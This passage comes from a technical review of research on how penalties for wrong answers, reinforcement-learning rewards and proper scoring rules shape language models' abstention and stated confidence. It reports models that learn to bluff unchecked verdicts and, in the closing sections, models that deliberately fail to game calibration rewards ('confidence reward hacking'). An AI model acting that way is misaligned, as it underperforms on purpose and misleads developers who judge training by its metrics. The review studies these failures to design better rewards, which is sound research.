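The models did not respond enough to the penalties. At penalties of 3 and 9, all four had negative scores without the check, so they would have done better by saying "I don't know" to every question. A negative score at a penalty of 3 means that fewer than 75% of the answers a model chose to give were right. The models therefore answered too often, but the scores don't show whether they overestimated their chances of being right or failed to apply the threshold.

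### Models that ignored the charge

Wang, Zhou and colleagues got a much more negative result in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (January 2026). In their test, RiskEval, they gave ten models questions from Humanity's Last Exam, GPQA Diamond (hard science questions) and GSM8K (school mathematics). They told the models in the prompt that a right answer earned 1 point, "ABSTAIN" earned 0 and a wrong answer lost L points, with L as high as 100. The models almost never abstained, even when the penalty was high enough that they should have skipped most of the harder questions.

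The models also stated their confidence, so Wang and colleagues could check whether each decision to answer or abstain was consistent with it. On GPQA, with penalties of 10 or more, GPT-5-nano stated 68% confidence on average, but answering improves the expected score only above 91%. Its decisions matched its stated confidence just 0.5% of the time, because it answered nearly every question even though its confidence was almost always too low to justify answering. An added instruction to base the decision on confidence made almost no difference.

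The stated confidence hardly changed with the penalty. The paper's abstract treats this as a shortcoming, but an appendix rightly calls it desirable, since the penalty for a mistake has no bearing on how likely the answer is to be right. The penalty should have changed only the decisions, but it did not.

### Why the two tests disagree

The most obvious difference is that Kalai and colleagues told the model to abstain if its confidence was below a stated threshold. Wang and colleagues gave only the points, so the model had to work out that a penalty of 10 implies a threshold of 91%. There is some evidence that stating a threshold affects decisions. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) found that GPT-4o abstained more as the threshold in its instructions rose. But it followed the threshold poorly and was often too cautious. At 80% confidence, it abstained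 half the time when the threshold was only about 46%.

Kalai and colleagues also described the scoring as credit for abstaining, while Wang and colleagues described it as a loss for errors. In *I-CALM*, Zong, Li and colleagues (2026) found that this difference can matter a great deal. They asked GPT-5 mini questions from PopQA, many of them about obscure people and places, and offered 1 point for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0.4 for abstaining. The model withheld 48% of the answers it would have got wrong. Raising the penalty from 1 to 100 increases the confidence needed to justify answering from 70% to over 99%, yet the model withheld 47%. Raising the credit for abstaining from 0.4 to 40 increased the share withheld to 78%. To maximise its score with 40 points for abstaining and 1 for a right answer, the model should never have answered, but it still answered 68% of the questions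 it could get right.

This is probably not the main explanation, though. Kalai and colleagues ran a small additional test that penalized errors instead of giving credit for abstaining, and got similar results.

A less obvious possible explanation is the request for a confidence number. Wang and colleagues asked for the model's best answer and its confidence, while Kalai and colleagues did not ask for a number. When Zong and colleagues removed the confidence request from their full prompt, the share of questions that GPT-5 mini answered fell from 56% to 25%. A model may withhold fewer doubtful answers when it can give them a low confidence number.

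The tasks differ too. SimpleQA asks for obscure facts, which a model often either knows or doesn't. GPQA and GSM8K require working out an answer, and GPQA also lists the options. The questions and the wording of the prompt can greatly change how often a model answers. Given only the question, GPT-5 mini answered 37% of SimpleQA in Kalai and colleagues' test and 97% of PopQA in Zong and colleagues' test. When Zong and colleagues told it to say "I don't know" if uncertain, it answered 29% of PopQA.

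The choice of models matters as well. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, took Kalai and colleagues' exact wording and gave it to much smaller open models. The main test covered twelve versions of four models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, taken from different stages of post-training. On 500 factual questions, their average abstention rates were:

| Prompt | No scoring rule | t = 50% | t = 75% | t = 90% |
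|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kalai and colleagues' wording | 4% | 24% | 20% | 19% |
| The same, plus a line allowing only an answer or "I abstain" | 54% | 93% | 91% | 92% |

Adding one line raised abstention by about 70 points, while raising the threshold from 50% to 90% slightly lowered it. On average, a model declined to answer 13.5% of questions at one threshold but answered them at a higher one. A model that had fixed beliefs and followed the rule would not do this. Rewording the rule also had a larger effect than changing the threshold. At the 75% threshold, one paraphrase produced 10% abstention and another produced 35%.

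Moon also tested four of these models on a cleaned-up version of SimpleQA, so the results are fairly comparable with those of Kalai and colleagues. Like the larger models, the four scored lower at thresholds of 75% and 90% than they would have by always abstaining, but none abstained detectably more at 90% than at 75%, as the larger models had. The prompt and questions were nearly the same, so the difference must come mostly from the models. Wang and colleagues mainly tested small or inexpensive models, such as GPT-5-nano and Gemini 2.5 Flash, so weaker models may account for part of their result.

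The small models misjudged their chances, and they also mostly ignored the threshold when told those chances. In another test, Moon showed them their own answer and the probability that it was correct, then asked whether to give it or abstain. On a scale where 1 means following the threshold exactly and 0 means ignoring it, they averaged 0.04. Qwen3-14B, a somewhat larger model, reached 0.46. But when it had to judge its own answers, with the line about abstaining in the prompt, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% increased its abstention by only 3.4 points.

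Other tests also suggest that models respond weakly. *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes frontier models as erratic when the threshold changes on hard mathematics problems, and Moon interprets the eleven-model sweep in *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) as showing a partial response to stated penalties. *Penalty-Framed No-Valid-Option MCQA* (2026) removed the right option from multiple-choice questions, and by Moon's account the instruction to abstain mattered more than the size of the penalty. However, a right answer in that test earned 4 points and a wrong one lost at most 2, so the implied thresholds ranged only from 11% to 33%, which limited how much effect the penalty could have.

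None of these studies gave the same models both Kalai and colleagues' prompt and RiskEval's on the same questions, so we can't tell how much each difference contributed. The best-supported reading is that a capable model abstains more when the prompt gives it a confidence threshold and tells it to abstain below it, but responds weakly to the size of the penalty for a wrong answer. The models in both main tests date from 2025, and stronger ones released since may do better.

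### Applying the threshold outside the model

A developer who knows the penalty for a wrong answer can use software to withhold any answer whose stated confidence is below t, instead of relying on the model to apply the threshold. Wang and colleagues calculated how this would have changed their models' scores, dividing each score by 1 + L so that large penalties didn't dominate. On Humanity's Last Exam, at penalties of 10 or more, it would have raised GPT-5-mini's average from −0.54 to −0.09. All ten models improved but still scored below zero, the score for always abstaining.

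The remaining losses come from overconfidence. GPT-5-mini's expected calibration error was 0.58 on Humanity's Last Exam, so its stated confidence in many wrong answers was high enough to pass the threshold. On GPQA, where its calibration error was only 0.09, the same rule raised its score from −0.18 to just above zero. An external threshold depends on the model honestly reporting calibrated confidence, which the penalty does not produce.

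Recalibrating the probabilities first can help, but the correction may not carry over to new questions. Moon asked each small model whether its answer was correct and adjusted the probability it gave to "True" using answers already marked right or wrong. When the adjustment was based on the same kinds of questions as the test, models using the external rule answered 46% of questions at a 50% threshold, 17% at 75% and 4% at 90%. At the 50% threshold, the rule clearly outscored the prompt with the added abstention line. When Moon based the adjustment on TriviaQA and applied it to PopQA, the rule let through too many wrong answers at the 75% threshold and scored worse than always abstaining.

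## What training with a charge for wrong answers does

A model that maximised its expected score would answer when its chance of being right, p, was above the threshold t, and abstain otherwise. Stating the penalty in the prompt rarely produces this behaviour. *Honesty over Accuracy* reports tests of eleven frontier models on school mathematics, medical and hard science questions, with stated penalties from 1 to 100 for an error. The models typically abstained on less than 1% of the questions and got more than 10% wrong. If one answer in ten is wrong, a penalty of 100 brings the average score to −9.1 per question, whereas abstaining every time would score zero.

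The same researchers then used this scoring rule, with its penalty L for errors, as the training reward and called the method Reinforced Hesitation. The model no longer has to work out a threshold from the penalty, because the training algorithm makes replies that lose points less likely.

### What changes when the penalty enters training

The researchers trained a separate copy of Qwen3-1.7B for each penalty size on Knights and Knaves puzzles, in which some people always lie and the others always tell the truth. The copy trained without a penalty almost never abstained. The copies trained with penalties of 1, 2 and 5 abstained on 5% to 15% of the easy puzzles and 60% to 95% of the hard ones. Accuracy on the puzzles they answered rose from 84% without a penalty to 95% at a penalty of 1 and above 99% at a penalty of 10.

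A larger model, Qwen3.5-4B, showed the same trade-off on competition mathematics. Raising the penalty from 0 to 10 cut wrong answers from 11.4% to 2.75% and raised abstention from almost nothing to 34.4%. Right answers fell from 88.6% to about 63%, so roughly three quarters of the answers that the penalty removed would have been right. With a penalty of 10, answering is worthwhile only when the chance of being right is above 91%, so abstaining is the better choice on problems with a 75% chance of success. Under grading with that penalty, training with it raises the model's average score from −0.25 to 0.35 points per problem.

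At a penalty of 20, however, the puzzle model ended up abstaining on everything, which scores zero. The model trained at 10 averaged 0.56 points per puzzle when the researchers graded it with a penalty of 20. That model had also come close to abstaining on everything during training. Around step 80, it abstained on 97% of the easy puzzles, but by step 300 the rate was back to 10%. The researchers take this recovery as evidence that the model was learning where to abstain, but the run at 20 shows that recovery is not guaranteed.

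### How abstention spreads to questions the model can answer

Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, studied the boundary between recovery and collapse using Qwen2.5-1.5B. Before training, the model abstained on 2% of held-out problems and was right on 70.1% of the GSM8K training problems it answered. A model with that accuracy that answers everything breaks even at a penalty of 0.701/0.299, or 2.34. They trained the model for 100 steps with penalties above and below this figure.

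| Penalty relative to break-even | Error charge L | Answer threshold t | Runs | Abstention after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| one quarter | 0.59 | 37% | 2 | 1% and 3% |
| 0.8 times | 1.88 | 65% | 1 | 3% |
| 1.25 times | 2.93 | 75% | 1 | 6% |
| 4 times | 9.38 | 90% | 2 | 99% or more in both |

The model didn't apply the threshold question by question in any of these runs. At four times the break-even penalty, it abstained on every problem it had solved in eight out of eight attempts before training. With a penalty below break-even, it still answered most problems on which its success rate was under the threshold. Whether it answered depended more on its average accuracy than on its chance of solving the particular problem.

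The training algorithm, GRPO, helps explain this. It samples several replies to one problem and reinforces those that score above the group's average. When p is 0.701 and L is 9.38, answering scores −2.10 on average and abstaining scores 0, so GRPO tends to reinforce the abstentions in a group that contains both. On a problem the model solves one time in five, answering scores −7.3 on average, and the push toward abstaining is stronger.

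When all eight sampled replies to an easy problem are right, each earns 1, none is above average, and the problem does nothing to push the model toward answering. The model uses the same weights and the same phrase, "I don't know", on every problem, so an update that makes the phrase likelier on a hard problem can also make it likelier on an easy one. Bottman and Oblomkov did not measure this spillover for abstention, but in a logic task they found that an update on one kind of problem shifted the model's verdict on another kind about as much as on the same kind.

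When the penalty was 1.25 times break-even, answering initially earned −0.18 on average, but accuracy rose past the 75% threshold within 40 steps, making answering the better choice. Some of that gain may have come from skipping hard problems, but most was probably real improvement, because accuracy rose from 71% to 79% over the same 40 steps in a run at the lowest penalty, where the model hardly ever abstained. At four times break-even, accuracy reached 80% in one run and 77% in the other, well short of the 90% needed, and the model had stopped answering by step 80. Only one run tested the penalty of 1.25 times break-even, so another might end differently.

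### When training teaches a model to bluff

Abstention is one case of a more general rule about rewards that pay for something no one checks. Suppose a model has to judge whether a program is correct. It can answer "buggy" and give an input on which the program fails, which software can verify. Or it can answer "correct", which no test can prove. Let the reward be u for the unchecked verdict and r for a verified bug. On a buggy program, "correct" is a bluff that pays u every time, while an honest attempt pays r only if the example works, which has probability p. The simplest prediction is that honesty survives if

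pr ÷ u > 1

If L is added to every score, "I don't know" always scores L, a right answer scores 1 + L and a wrong answer scores 0. Answering then has the higher expected score when p(1 + L) > L, which is the usual threshold. Bluffing in this case means falsely claiming not to know.

Bottman and Oblomkov's main result adds a term for programs that really are correct. On those programs, "correct" is the right answer, and reinforcing it there also makes it likelier on buggy ones. To a first approximation, a GRPO step makes the model more honest exactly when

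pr ÷ u > 1 + k

where k is the strength of that extra pull, and p is now the model's success rate averaged mainly over cases where it still gives both verdicts. In the abstention runs there is no such second group, so k is zero.

Both p and k change during training. As the model settles on the right verdict for correct programs, those programs influence training less, so a run can first move towards bluffing and then recover. In one run that started at pr/u = 1.25, a code model's detection of buggy programs fell from 66% to zero, then recovered to 39% by step 100. Across seven combinations of model and task, no run that started with pr/u above 1 ended in collapse.

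When pr/u is below 1, whether a model ends up honest depends on whether its honest attempts improve quickly enough to avoid being crowded out by bluffs. To show that this improvement is decisive, Bottman and Oblomkov trained models to say whether a conclusion follows from given facts and rules. They compared a real checker with a lottery that rewarded honest attempts at random, with the same average reward at the start. At pr/u = 0.95, all four models trained with the checker bluffed more at first but then recovered, ending 68% to 85% honest. All four trained with the lottery ended at 1% or less. The lottery gave no extra reward for better attempts, so nothing in the training pushed the success rate up.

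Increasing the reward for the honest verdict does not always help. At pr/u = 3, two code models began reporting nonexistent bugs. The share of correct programs they labeled correct fell from 80% to 45% for one model and from 74% to 52% for the other.

It worked better to start with a generous reward for honest attempts and cut it once the success rate had risen. On the harder version of the logic task, models trained this way stayed at least 67% honest, while models trained at the same payoff from the start fell to between 4% and 15%. The equivalent for abstention would be to start with a small penalty and raise it as accuracy improves, but Bottman and Oblomkov did not test this.

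The collapsed models still distinguished the cases internally. For the easier logic task, a simple classifier fitted to the model's activations from before training still separated the two kinds of problem after training, with an AUROC of 0.92 to 0.99.

### Why a collapsed model stays silent

Developers usually expect the penalty for drifting from the starting model to prevent such extremes. Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient*, show why it may not. Let x be the probability that the model attempts an answer to a question, and b the strength of the drift penalty. The push on the log odds of answering is

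x(1 − x) × [p − (1 − p)L − b × (change in log odds since the start)]

The first part of the bracket comes from the reward and the last part from the drift penalty, which pulls the model back towards its starting behaviour. Both are multiplied by x(1 − x), which is 0.25 when the model answers half the time and about 0.0001 when it answers once in ten thousand attempts. The pull back towards answering therefore fades as the model gets close to never answering, which is when a strong pull would matter most. The same problem is easier to see in sampling. Once every sampled reply abstains, every reward is zero, and the model has nothing to learn from.

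In Che and colleagues' analysis, the shrinking factor causes collapse only if answering everything loses points on average and questions share the part of the model that decides whether to answer. If each question instead had its own adjustable probability, training would slow as that probability neared zero, but with a weak drift penalty it would still move toward the right decision on nearly every question. Answering everything often loses points on hard material. Che and colleagues cite a test of factual knowledge on which at least 33 of some 36 frontier models scored below zero with a penalty of only 1.

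A developer who watched only the average training reward could also mistake the collapse for steady improvement. The reward starts below zero and rises towards it as the model stops answering, with the gap shrinking roughly in inverse proportion to training time.

Che and colleagues tested the mechanism on Qwen2.5-1.5B with a mix of factual questions, some that it usually got right and others that it usually got wrong. The model had to begin each response with one of two tokens, which committed it to either answering or refusing. On 500 held-out questions of the easier kind, the median probability of answering fell from 1.000 to 0.008 or less within ten training steps in all three runs. When the researchers forced the model to answer, it was right 94% to 97% of the time, so training had not removed its ability to answer correctly.

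A control run removed the reward signal from the hard questions and changed nothing else. The median stayed at 1.000, so the losses on hard questions had made the model stop answering easy ones. At the end of the collapsed run, the measured push from the reward was zero and the pull from the drift penalty was almost zero.

Collapse is not always permanent. A single run with a 7-billion-parameter model also collapsed within ten steps and answered almost nothing for about 6,000 more, longer than most developers would wait, but then began answering again. By the end, the model's median probability of answering the easier questions was 1.0 and its mean was 0.65. The choice between two tokens is also artificial, and the researchers did not test models that can refuse in their own words. However, Bottman and Oblomkov's runs show that collapse also happens without that restriction.

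### Adapting the penalty to the question or the user

Some training with a penalty has worked without a collapse. *TruthRL* (2025) uses GRPO with a reward of 1 for a right answer, 0 for abstaining and −1 for a wrong answer. Unlike a right-or-wrong reward, this scores an abstention above an error in any group of sampled responses that contains both. During training, abstention rose on one set of questions and fell on another, so the model was not simply becoming more cautious. With a penalty of 1, answering scores higher on average than abstaining if the chance of being right is above 50%. Che and colleagues suggest that answering may not have been a losing strategy on average for TruthRL's curated training questions.

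Pan, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *TIAR*, tried to make this reward depend on difficulty. For each question, they estimate the model's chance of success from *a*, the share of its attempted answers that are right. They then add 1 − 2*a* to the training signal for abstentions. If one attempt in four is right, abstaining gets a bonus of 0.5; if three in four are right, it gets a penalty of 0.5. The bonus changes sign at *a* = 50%, where answering and abstaining already earn the same expected reward under the three-level scheme, so it changes how strongly the model is pushed toward one or the other but doesn't move the threshold.

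When Pan and colleagues added the bonus directly to the reward, it raised the average reward across each group of replies to hard questions. This weakened the signal for the rare right answers, and accuracy fell from 67.1% to 66.3%. Their final method adds the bonus after GRPO has compared the replies, which leaves the signal for right and wrong answers unchanged.

The benefit is small at best. Pan and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B for 20 steps on 656 questions, then scored its abstentions by F1, which combines how many unanswerable questions it declines with how often its abstentions are justified. The model scored higher than one trained with the three-level reward on 17 of 31 datasets. If each dataset were a coin toss, at least 17 wins would occur about 36% of the time. In the abstract, they claim the best F1 in five of six categories, but in the main results the Llama model scores highest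 in only one and ties in another. Each result comes from a single training run.

Another remedy, letting the user choose the threshold, worked poorly in two studies. In *Honesty over Accuracy*, the researchers trained one model on mathematics with varying penalties and stated each penalty in the prompt. The model's abstention rate rose by only 8 percentage points between the lowest and highest penalty, compared with 34 points for models trained separately. In *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning*, first posted in December 2025, the researchers sampled a threshold at random for each training question and set the penalty to match. The model abstained at about the same rate whatever threshold the prompt stated, and it abstained too often when errors carried no penalty.

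*Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets*, from October 2026, traces that failure to a detail of GRPO. The standard algorithm subtracts the group's average reward from each reply's reward, then divides by the group's standard deviation. Suppose a group of eight replies contains seven abstentions and one wrong answer. After the division, the wrong answer's signal is −2.65 whether the penalty is 1 or 9, because the larger penalty raises the standard deviation in proportion. The same happens in any group with only two different rewards. The size of the penalty affects the signal only in groups that contain right answers, wrong answers and abstentions, and such groups were rare.

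Che and colleagues derive the same effect for models that rarely answer. A lone right answer gets +2.65 and a lone wrong one gets −2.65, so the algorithm behaves as if every penalty were 1. A developer who sets a penalty of 9 so that the model answers only when it is more than 90% confident may be training it to answer whenever it is more than 50% confident.

The October method, RLEC, drops the division. That restores the signal, but the penalty t/(1 − t) grows without limit as the threshold t approaches 100%, so a few questions with high thresholds can dominate training. Multiplying all the rewards for a question by 1 − t keeps them within bounds. A right answer then earns 1 − t and a wrong one loses t, so the threshold is still t. With this scaling from the start, the model failed to learn to distinguish thresholds, so RLEC begins with the original rewards and introduces the scaling gradually.

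After training on 30,000 mathematics and HotpotQA questions, Qwen3-4B did respond to the stated threshold. As the threshold rose from 10% to 90%, average abstention over eight tests rose from about 19% to 49%, and accuracy on the questions the model answered rose from about 68% to 81%. The differences between thresholds nearly disappeared when the researchers restored the division, which is good evidence for their diagnosis of the earlier failure. That diagnosis may not explain the weak response in *Honesty over Accuracy*, because at least the puzzle runs in that study used a version of GRPO that already omits the division.

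RLEC's control is still imperfect, with 81% accuracy at the 90% threshold. Most of the shortfall comes from questions about obscure facts. On a verified version of SimpleQA, the model's accuracy was an average of 38 percentage points below the threshold, compared with 39 for ordinary training. RLEC had a lower average score than RLCR, the method of Damani and colleagues that adds a Brier penalty, with the 4-billion-parameter model (0.214 against 0.235), but a higher one with a 30-billion-parameter model (0.261 against 0.236). For RLCR's scores, software withheld answers whose stated confidence was below the threshold.

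### From abstention back to stated confidence

These studies counted right answers, errors and abstentions. None measured the confidence a model states after training with a fixed penalty. The RLEC paper does plot an "implicit confidence profile", but the model never states a number, and the profile is inferred from how often it abstains at each threshold.

It is therefore unknown whether a fixed penalty skews stated confidence. The penalty does not directly reward misreporting, but if training can spread "I don't know" from hard questions to easy ones, it might also lead the model to state probabilities that are too low.

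*CalibraRL* (2026) comes close to testing what a charge for wrong answers does. It trains models that answer from retrieved documents, with a reward of 1 for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one. ECE on answered questions fell on all three question sets for both models. But the reward also includes a penalty on stated confidence, shaped like the Brier score, and a term that adapts the reward for abstaining, so the improvement is weak evidence of what the charge does by itself.

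Che and colleagues also propose replacing abstention with reported confidence. During training, the model must answer every question and state its confidence, which is graded with a Brier score, and it earns a separate reward for correctness. Software applies the threshold only after training. Because the model can't abstain during training, the factor x(1 − x) disappears. As in RLCR, the correctness reward keeps the model from learning to give wrong answers. Tan and colleagues found that training on the Brier score alone cut a model's accuracy from 31% to under 1%, while training on a scaled logarithmic score plus a correctness reward raised it to 72%.

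The repair raised the 1.5-billion-parameter model's accuracy from 43% to 69% on the same mixture of questions that had caused the collapse. The share of easier questions it would answer under the threshold rose from 47% to about 80%, and its Brier penalty fell from 0.27 to 0.22. The larger model ended with 94% accuracy, 98% of questions answered and a Brier penalty of 0.05. However, the confidence came from a small classifier reading the model's internal state, so the experiment does not show that a model would write calibrated numbers in its replies.

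In the behaviourally calibrated training of December 2025, after random thresholds failed, the researchers had the model state a confidence with each answer and averaged the threshold-based reward over every threshold from 0 to 1. By Schervish's construction, averaging these one-sided penalties gives a proper score, and weighting every threshold equally gives the RLCR reward.

They trained Qwen3-4B on mathematics and measured calibration with a smoothed version of ECE:

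| Test | Measure | Before training | Right-or-wrong reward | Averaged charge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | Calibration error | 0.330 | 0.223 | 0.032 |
| AIME 2024 | Accuracy | 59.0% | 70.5% | 75.5% |
| AIME 2025 | Calibration error | 0.450 | 0.301 | 0.077 |
| AIME 2025 | Accuracy | 46.6% | 60.8% | 62.1% |
| BeyondAIME (harder) | Calibration error | 0.632 | 0.560 | 0.177 |
| BeyondAIME (harder) | Accuracy | 29.1% | 36.1% | 39.5% |

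Calibration improved on all three tests with no loss of accuracy. On BeyondAIME, AUROC also rose, from 0.786 with the right-or-wrong reward to 0.902.

The benefit carried over only partly to factual questions. On SimpleQA, the calibration error fell from 0.821 to 0.459 and AUROC rose from 0.561 to 0.704. But the model was right only 5.8% of the time, so with an error of 0.459, its average stated confidence was probably still around 50%.

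## Honest scoring rules that punish one direction of error more

An honest scoring rule can treat errors unevenly, as Winkler showed in 1994, even though multiplying the Brier penalty for one outcome moves the best report away from the honest one. According to Winkler's *Evaluating Probabilities*, the proper scoring rules then in use were all symmetric in that a calibrated forecaster expects the worst score when the probability is 50%. Under the Brier score, for example, an honest forecaster expects a penalty of 0.25 at a probability of 50% but only 0.09 at 10%. A forecaster in a desert can therefore outscore one in a rainy city without being more skilled.

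Winkler developed a family of asymmetric proper rules that reflect skill better and make scores from different situations easier to compare. He applied a quadratic one to a large set of rain forecasts from the US National Weather Service. Such a rule can have its low point at the long-run frequency of rain instead of at 50%.

One way to build such a rule is to start with the long-run frequency r. The score is the Brier penalty for reporting r, minus the penalty for the actual report q, divided by a number D. When q is above r, D is (1 − r)², and when q is below r, D is r². If the forecaster believes p, the expected score is

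[(p − r)² − (q − p)²] ÷ D

For reports q on the same side of r as the forecaster's belief p, D is constant, so the best report is p. Any q on the other side is further from p than r is, so its expected score is negative, while the expected score of an honest report is never below zero. The rule is therefore proper, but its penalties can be very lopsided. When r is 20%, D is 0.64 for reports above r and 0.04 for reports below it, so a forecaster who believes exactly 20% loses 0.016 in expected score by reporting 30% and 0.25 by reporting 10%.

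The skill score discussed earlier also divides by 0.64 or 0.04, but its divisor depends on whether it rained, which moves the best report from 20% to 1.5%. Here the divisor depends on the report instead, which leaves the honest report best.

### When the exact probability is out of reach

This kind of asymmetry matters only when the reported probability differs from the true one. Suppose the true chance is 70% and the forecaster can report only 50% or 90%, each 20 points off. On top of the penalty that no report could avoid, the logarithmic score adds an average of 0.154 for reporting 90% and 0.082 for reporting 50%. The Brier score adds 0.04 for either. Both rules are proper, but a forecaster minimising the average penalty would choose 50% under the logarithmic score and could choose either under the Brier score.

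The slopes derived earlier, 2 × (q − p) for the expected Brier penalty and (q − p) ÷ (q(1 − q)) for the logarithmic one, explain the difference. The extra expected penalty for a misreport is the slope added up from p to q. For the Brier score, the multiplier on q − p is always 2, so misses of equal size in either direction add the same penalty. For the logarithmic score, the multiplier is 4.8 at 70%, rising to 11.1 at 90% and falling to 4 at 50%.

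That multiplier is smallest at 50% and grows towards both ends, so the logarithmic score penalizes reports that are too extreme more heavily, whether they are too high or too low. When the true chance is 30%, reporting 10% adds 0.154 to the expected penalty, while reporting 50% adds 0.082. When a model reports its confidence in an answer, the score therefore punishes overconfidence more if the answer is probably right and underconfidence more if it is probably wrong.

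This tilt matters when something stops the report from matching the forecaster's average estimate, such as rounding, random variation in what a model writes, or training that ends too early. Being unsure of the true chance is not enough, because a forecaster torn between 60% and 80% does best to report 70% under any proper rule.

### Distributions that are too wide or too narrow

The same issue arises when the forecast is a probability distribution over a quantity, such as next week's Covid-19 deaths. Buchweitz and colleagues worked out whether common proper scoring rules penalize a distribution more for being too wide or too narrow.

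One popular rule, continuous ranked probability (CRP) loss, goes through each possible value, computes a Brier penalty for the forecast probability that the outcome will be at or below it, and adds up the penalties. It punishes forecasts that are too wide more than forecasts that are too narrow. Doubling the true spread adds twice as much loss as halving it.

CRP loss penalizes doubling the spread twice as much as halving it because of its units. Reporting a spread of 2 when the truth is 1 adds as much loss as reporting 1 when the truth is 2. Halving the scale turns the second mistake into reporting one half when the truth is 1. CRP loss is measured in the same units as the outcome, so this also halves the loss. Quadratic loss, the version of the Brier score for continuous distributions, is measured in the inverse of those units, so it penalizes halving the spread twice as much as doubling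 it. The Brier score still treats the 50% and 90% reports evenly because a yes-or-no forecast has no separate spread to get wrong.

The logarithmic score usually penalises a distribution that is too wide less than one that is too narrow. For a normal distribution (the bell curve), doubling the spread adds 0.32 to the expected loss and halving it adds 0.81. But Buchweitz and colleagues found families of distributions for which the logarithmic score penalises the narrow one less. Most of the rules they studied penalise a forecast that is too high by a fixed amount the same as one that is too low by that amount. The logarithmic score does so if the true distribution is symmetric.

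These leanings can change how forecasters rank. Buchweitz and colleagues ranked ten of the leading teams that submitted death forecasts to the Covid-19 Forecast Hub, using both the logarithmic score and CRP loss. Switching from the logarithmic score to CRP loss moved SteveMcConnell-CovidComplete from sixth to second and OliverWyman-Navigator from fourth to eighth. The forecasters in first, third and tenth place did not move. Forecasters with relatively wide distributions generally ranked at least as high under the logarithmic score as under CRP loss, and those with narrow ones ranked at least as high under CRP loss. A retail sales competition showed the same pattern. The overall pattern fits the theory, though the theory may not explain every change in rank because real forecasters differ in more than spread.

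Buchweitz and colleagues also show that forecasters can gain by hedging when conditions shift. Suppose past outcomes had a spread of 1, but the forecaster expects the next one to come from a normal distribution with a spread of either 2 or 0.5, with equal probability. If the forecaster must report a single normal distribution, the best spread is 1.46 under the logarithmic score and 1.15 under CRP loss. An even mixture of the two distributions would be the best report under both rules, so the choice of rule matters here only because the forecaster cannot submit that mixture.

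### Rewards under which failing on purpose never pays

Tan and colleagues ran the most direct test of such tilts on language models. A right answer with stated confidence c earns f(c), and a wrong one earns g(c). They required that no stated confidence earn a higher expected reward than the honest one, and that a better chance of being right never lower the expected reward. The second requirement rules out the deliberate failure described earlier, which they call confidence reward hacking.

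Let h(c) stand for f′(c) ÷ (c − 1). A reward meets both requirements exactly when

- g′(c) ÷ c equals the same h(c) at every confidence;
- h(c) is never positive;
- f is at least as large as g as c approaches zero.

The equality restates the earlier test for a proper rule. The sign of h(c) ensures that more confidence never lowers the reward for a right answer or raises it for a wrong one. Together, these conditions make the honest report optimal, and if h(c) is always negative, the honest report is the only optimal one.

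The last condition, which concerns deliberate failure, extends Damani and colleagues' condition from a fixed correctness bonus to bonuses that vary with confidence. The slope of an honest model's expected reward is f(p) − g(p), which never decreases as confidence rises, so if the slope isn't negative near zero confidence, it isn't negative at any confidence.

Every reward that passes can be built from the error charges described earlier, t/(1 − t) for a threshold t, plus an optional flat bonus for right answers. Adding up the scores evenly over every threshold below the stated confidence gives

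f(c) = c

g(c) = c + ln(1 − c)

Tan and colleagues call this the Brier-log hybrid. At low confidence it behaves like half of the RLCR reward, which combines correctness with a Brier penalty. As confidence approaches certainty, the penalty for being wrong grows without limit, as it does in the logarithmic score. The same sum gives RLCR if each threshold t is weighted by 2(1 − t), which limits the largest penalties.

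### Models that learned to give up

Doubling the Brier penalty in RLCR without raising the correctness bonus breaks the last condition. An honest attempt then scores p(2p − 1) on average, which is negative when p, the chance of success, is below 50%. Deliberate failure scores 0, so it is the better choice on those questions. Under the unscaled logarithmic penalty discussed earlier, deliberate failure is better when p is below about 65%.

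Tan and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B with both of these rewards on four sets of questions: BigMath, the harder DeepMath, HotpotQA, and a modified HotpotQA with evidence removed, much as in Damani and colleagues' experiment. Easy questions kept both relevant texts, medium questions lost one, and hard questions lost both. The model's accuracy after training was:

| Questions | Right-or-wrong reward | Logarithmic penalty, bonus of 1 | Doubled Brier penalty, bonus of 1 | RLCR |
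|---|---|---|---|---|
| BigMath, easy | 95.4% | 93.9% | 95.3% | 95.3% |
| BigMath, hard | 32.3% | 27.5% | 31.9% | 31.2% |
| DeepMath | 42.4% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 40.6% |
| HotpotQA | 65.7% | 64.7% | 65.1% | 65.0% |
| Modified HotpotQA, easy | 62.7% | 20.2% | 53.0% | 63.2% |
| Modified HotpotQA, medium | 42.5% | 6.2% | 23.2% | 41.8% |
| Modified HotpotQA, hard | 21.0% | 2.0% | 9.6% | 20.3% |

On modified HotpotQA, the model trained with the doubled Brier penalty lost about a sixth of its right answers on easy questions and more than half on hard ones. The theory predicts this pattern, because giving up raises the expected reward only where success is unlikely. In the last step of that training run, the model answered one question eight times. Six times it replied "Unknown" or something similar with a confidence of 0, and twice it guessed "Hog", with confidences of 60 and 70.

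With the logarithmic penalty, the model's expected calibration error (ECE) on modified HotpotQA was 0.02 and its AUROC was 0.97, both far better than with RLCR, but it answered only 9.5% of the questions correctly. A developer who checked only calibration would have thought the training had worked well. The scores were good because most of the model's answers were deliberately wrong, which made it easy to predict which ones would be wrong.

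The incentive doesn't always produce the behaviour. Qwen2.5-3B began with 25% accuracy on BigMath, well below both break-even points, yet it learned to solve the problems and lost little or no accuracy. On DeepMath it began with 16% and gave up completely. The larger Qwen3-4B did not give up on DeepMath under either reward. Gemma 4 E2B, the third model in the study, lost accuracy on modified HotpotQA with the doubled Brier penalty but not with the logarithmic one, although in theory the logarithmic penalty creates a stronger incentive to give up. Tan and colleagues do not establish exactly when the hacking appears.

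### From lenient to harsh on overconfidence

The main experiment uses eight rewards under which failing on purpose never benefits the model, ordered from most to least expected overconfidence. The right-or-wrong reward is at one end, RLCR is in the middle and the hybrid is at the other end. Two adjustable families, Overconfidence-k and Underconfidence-k, fall between these three, and a larger k means a stronger tilt.

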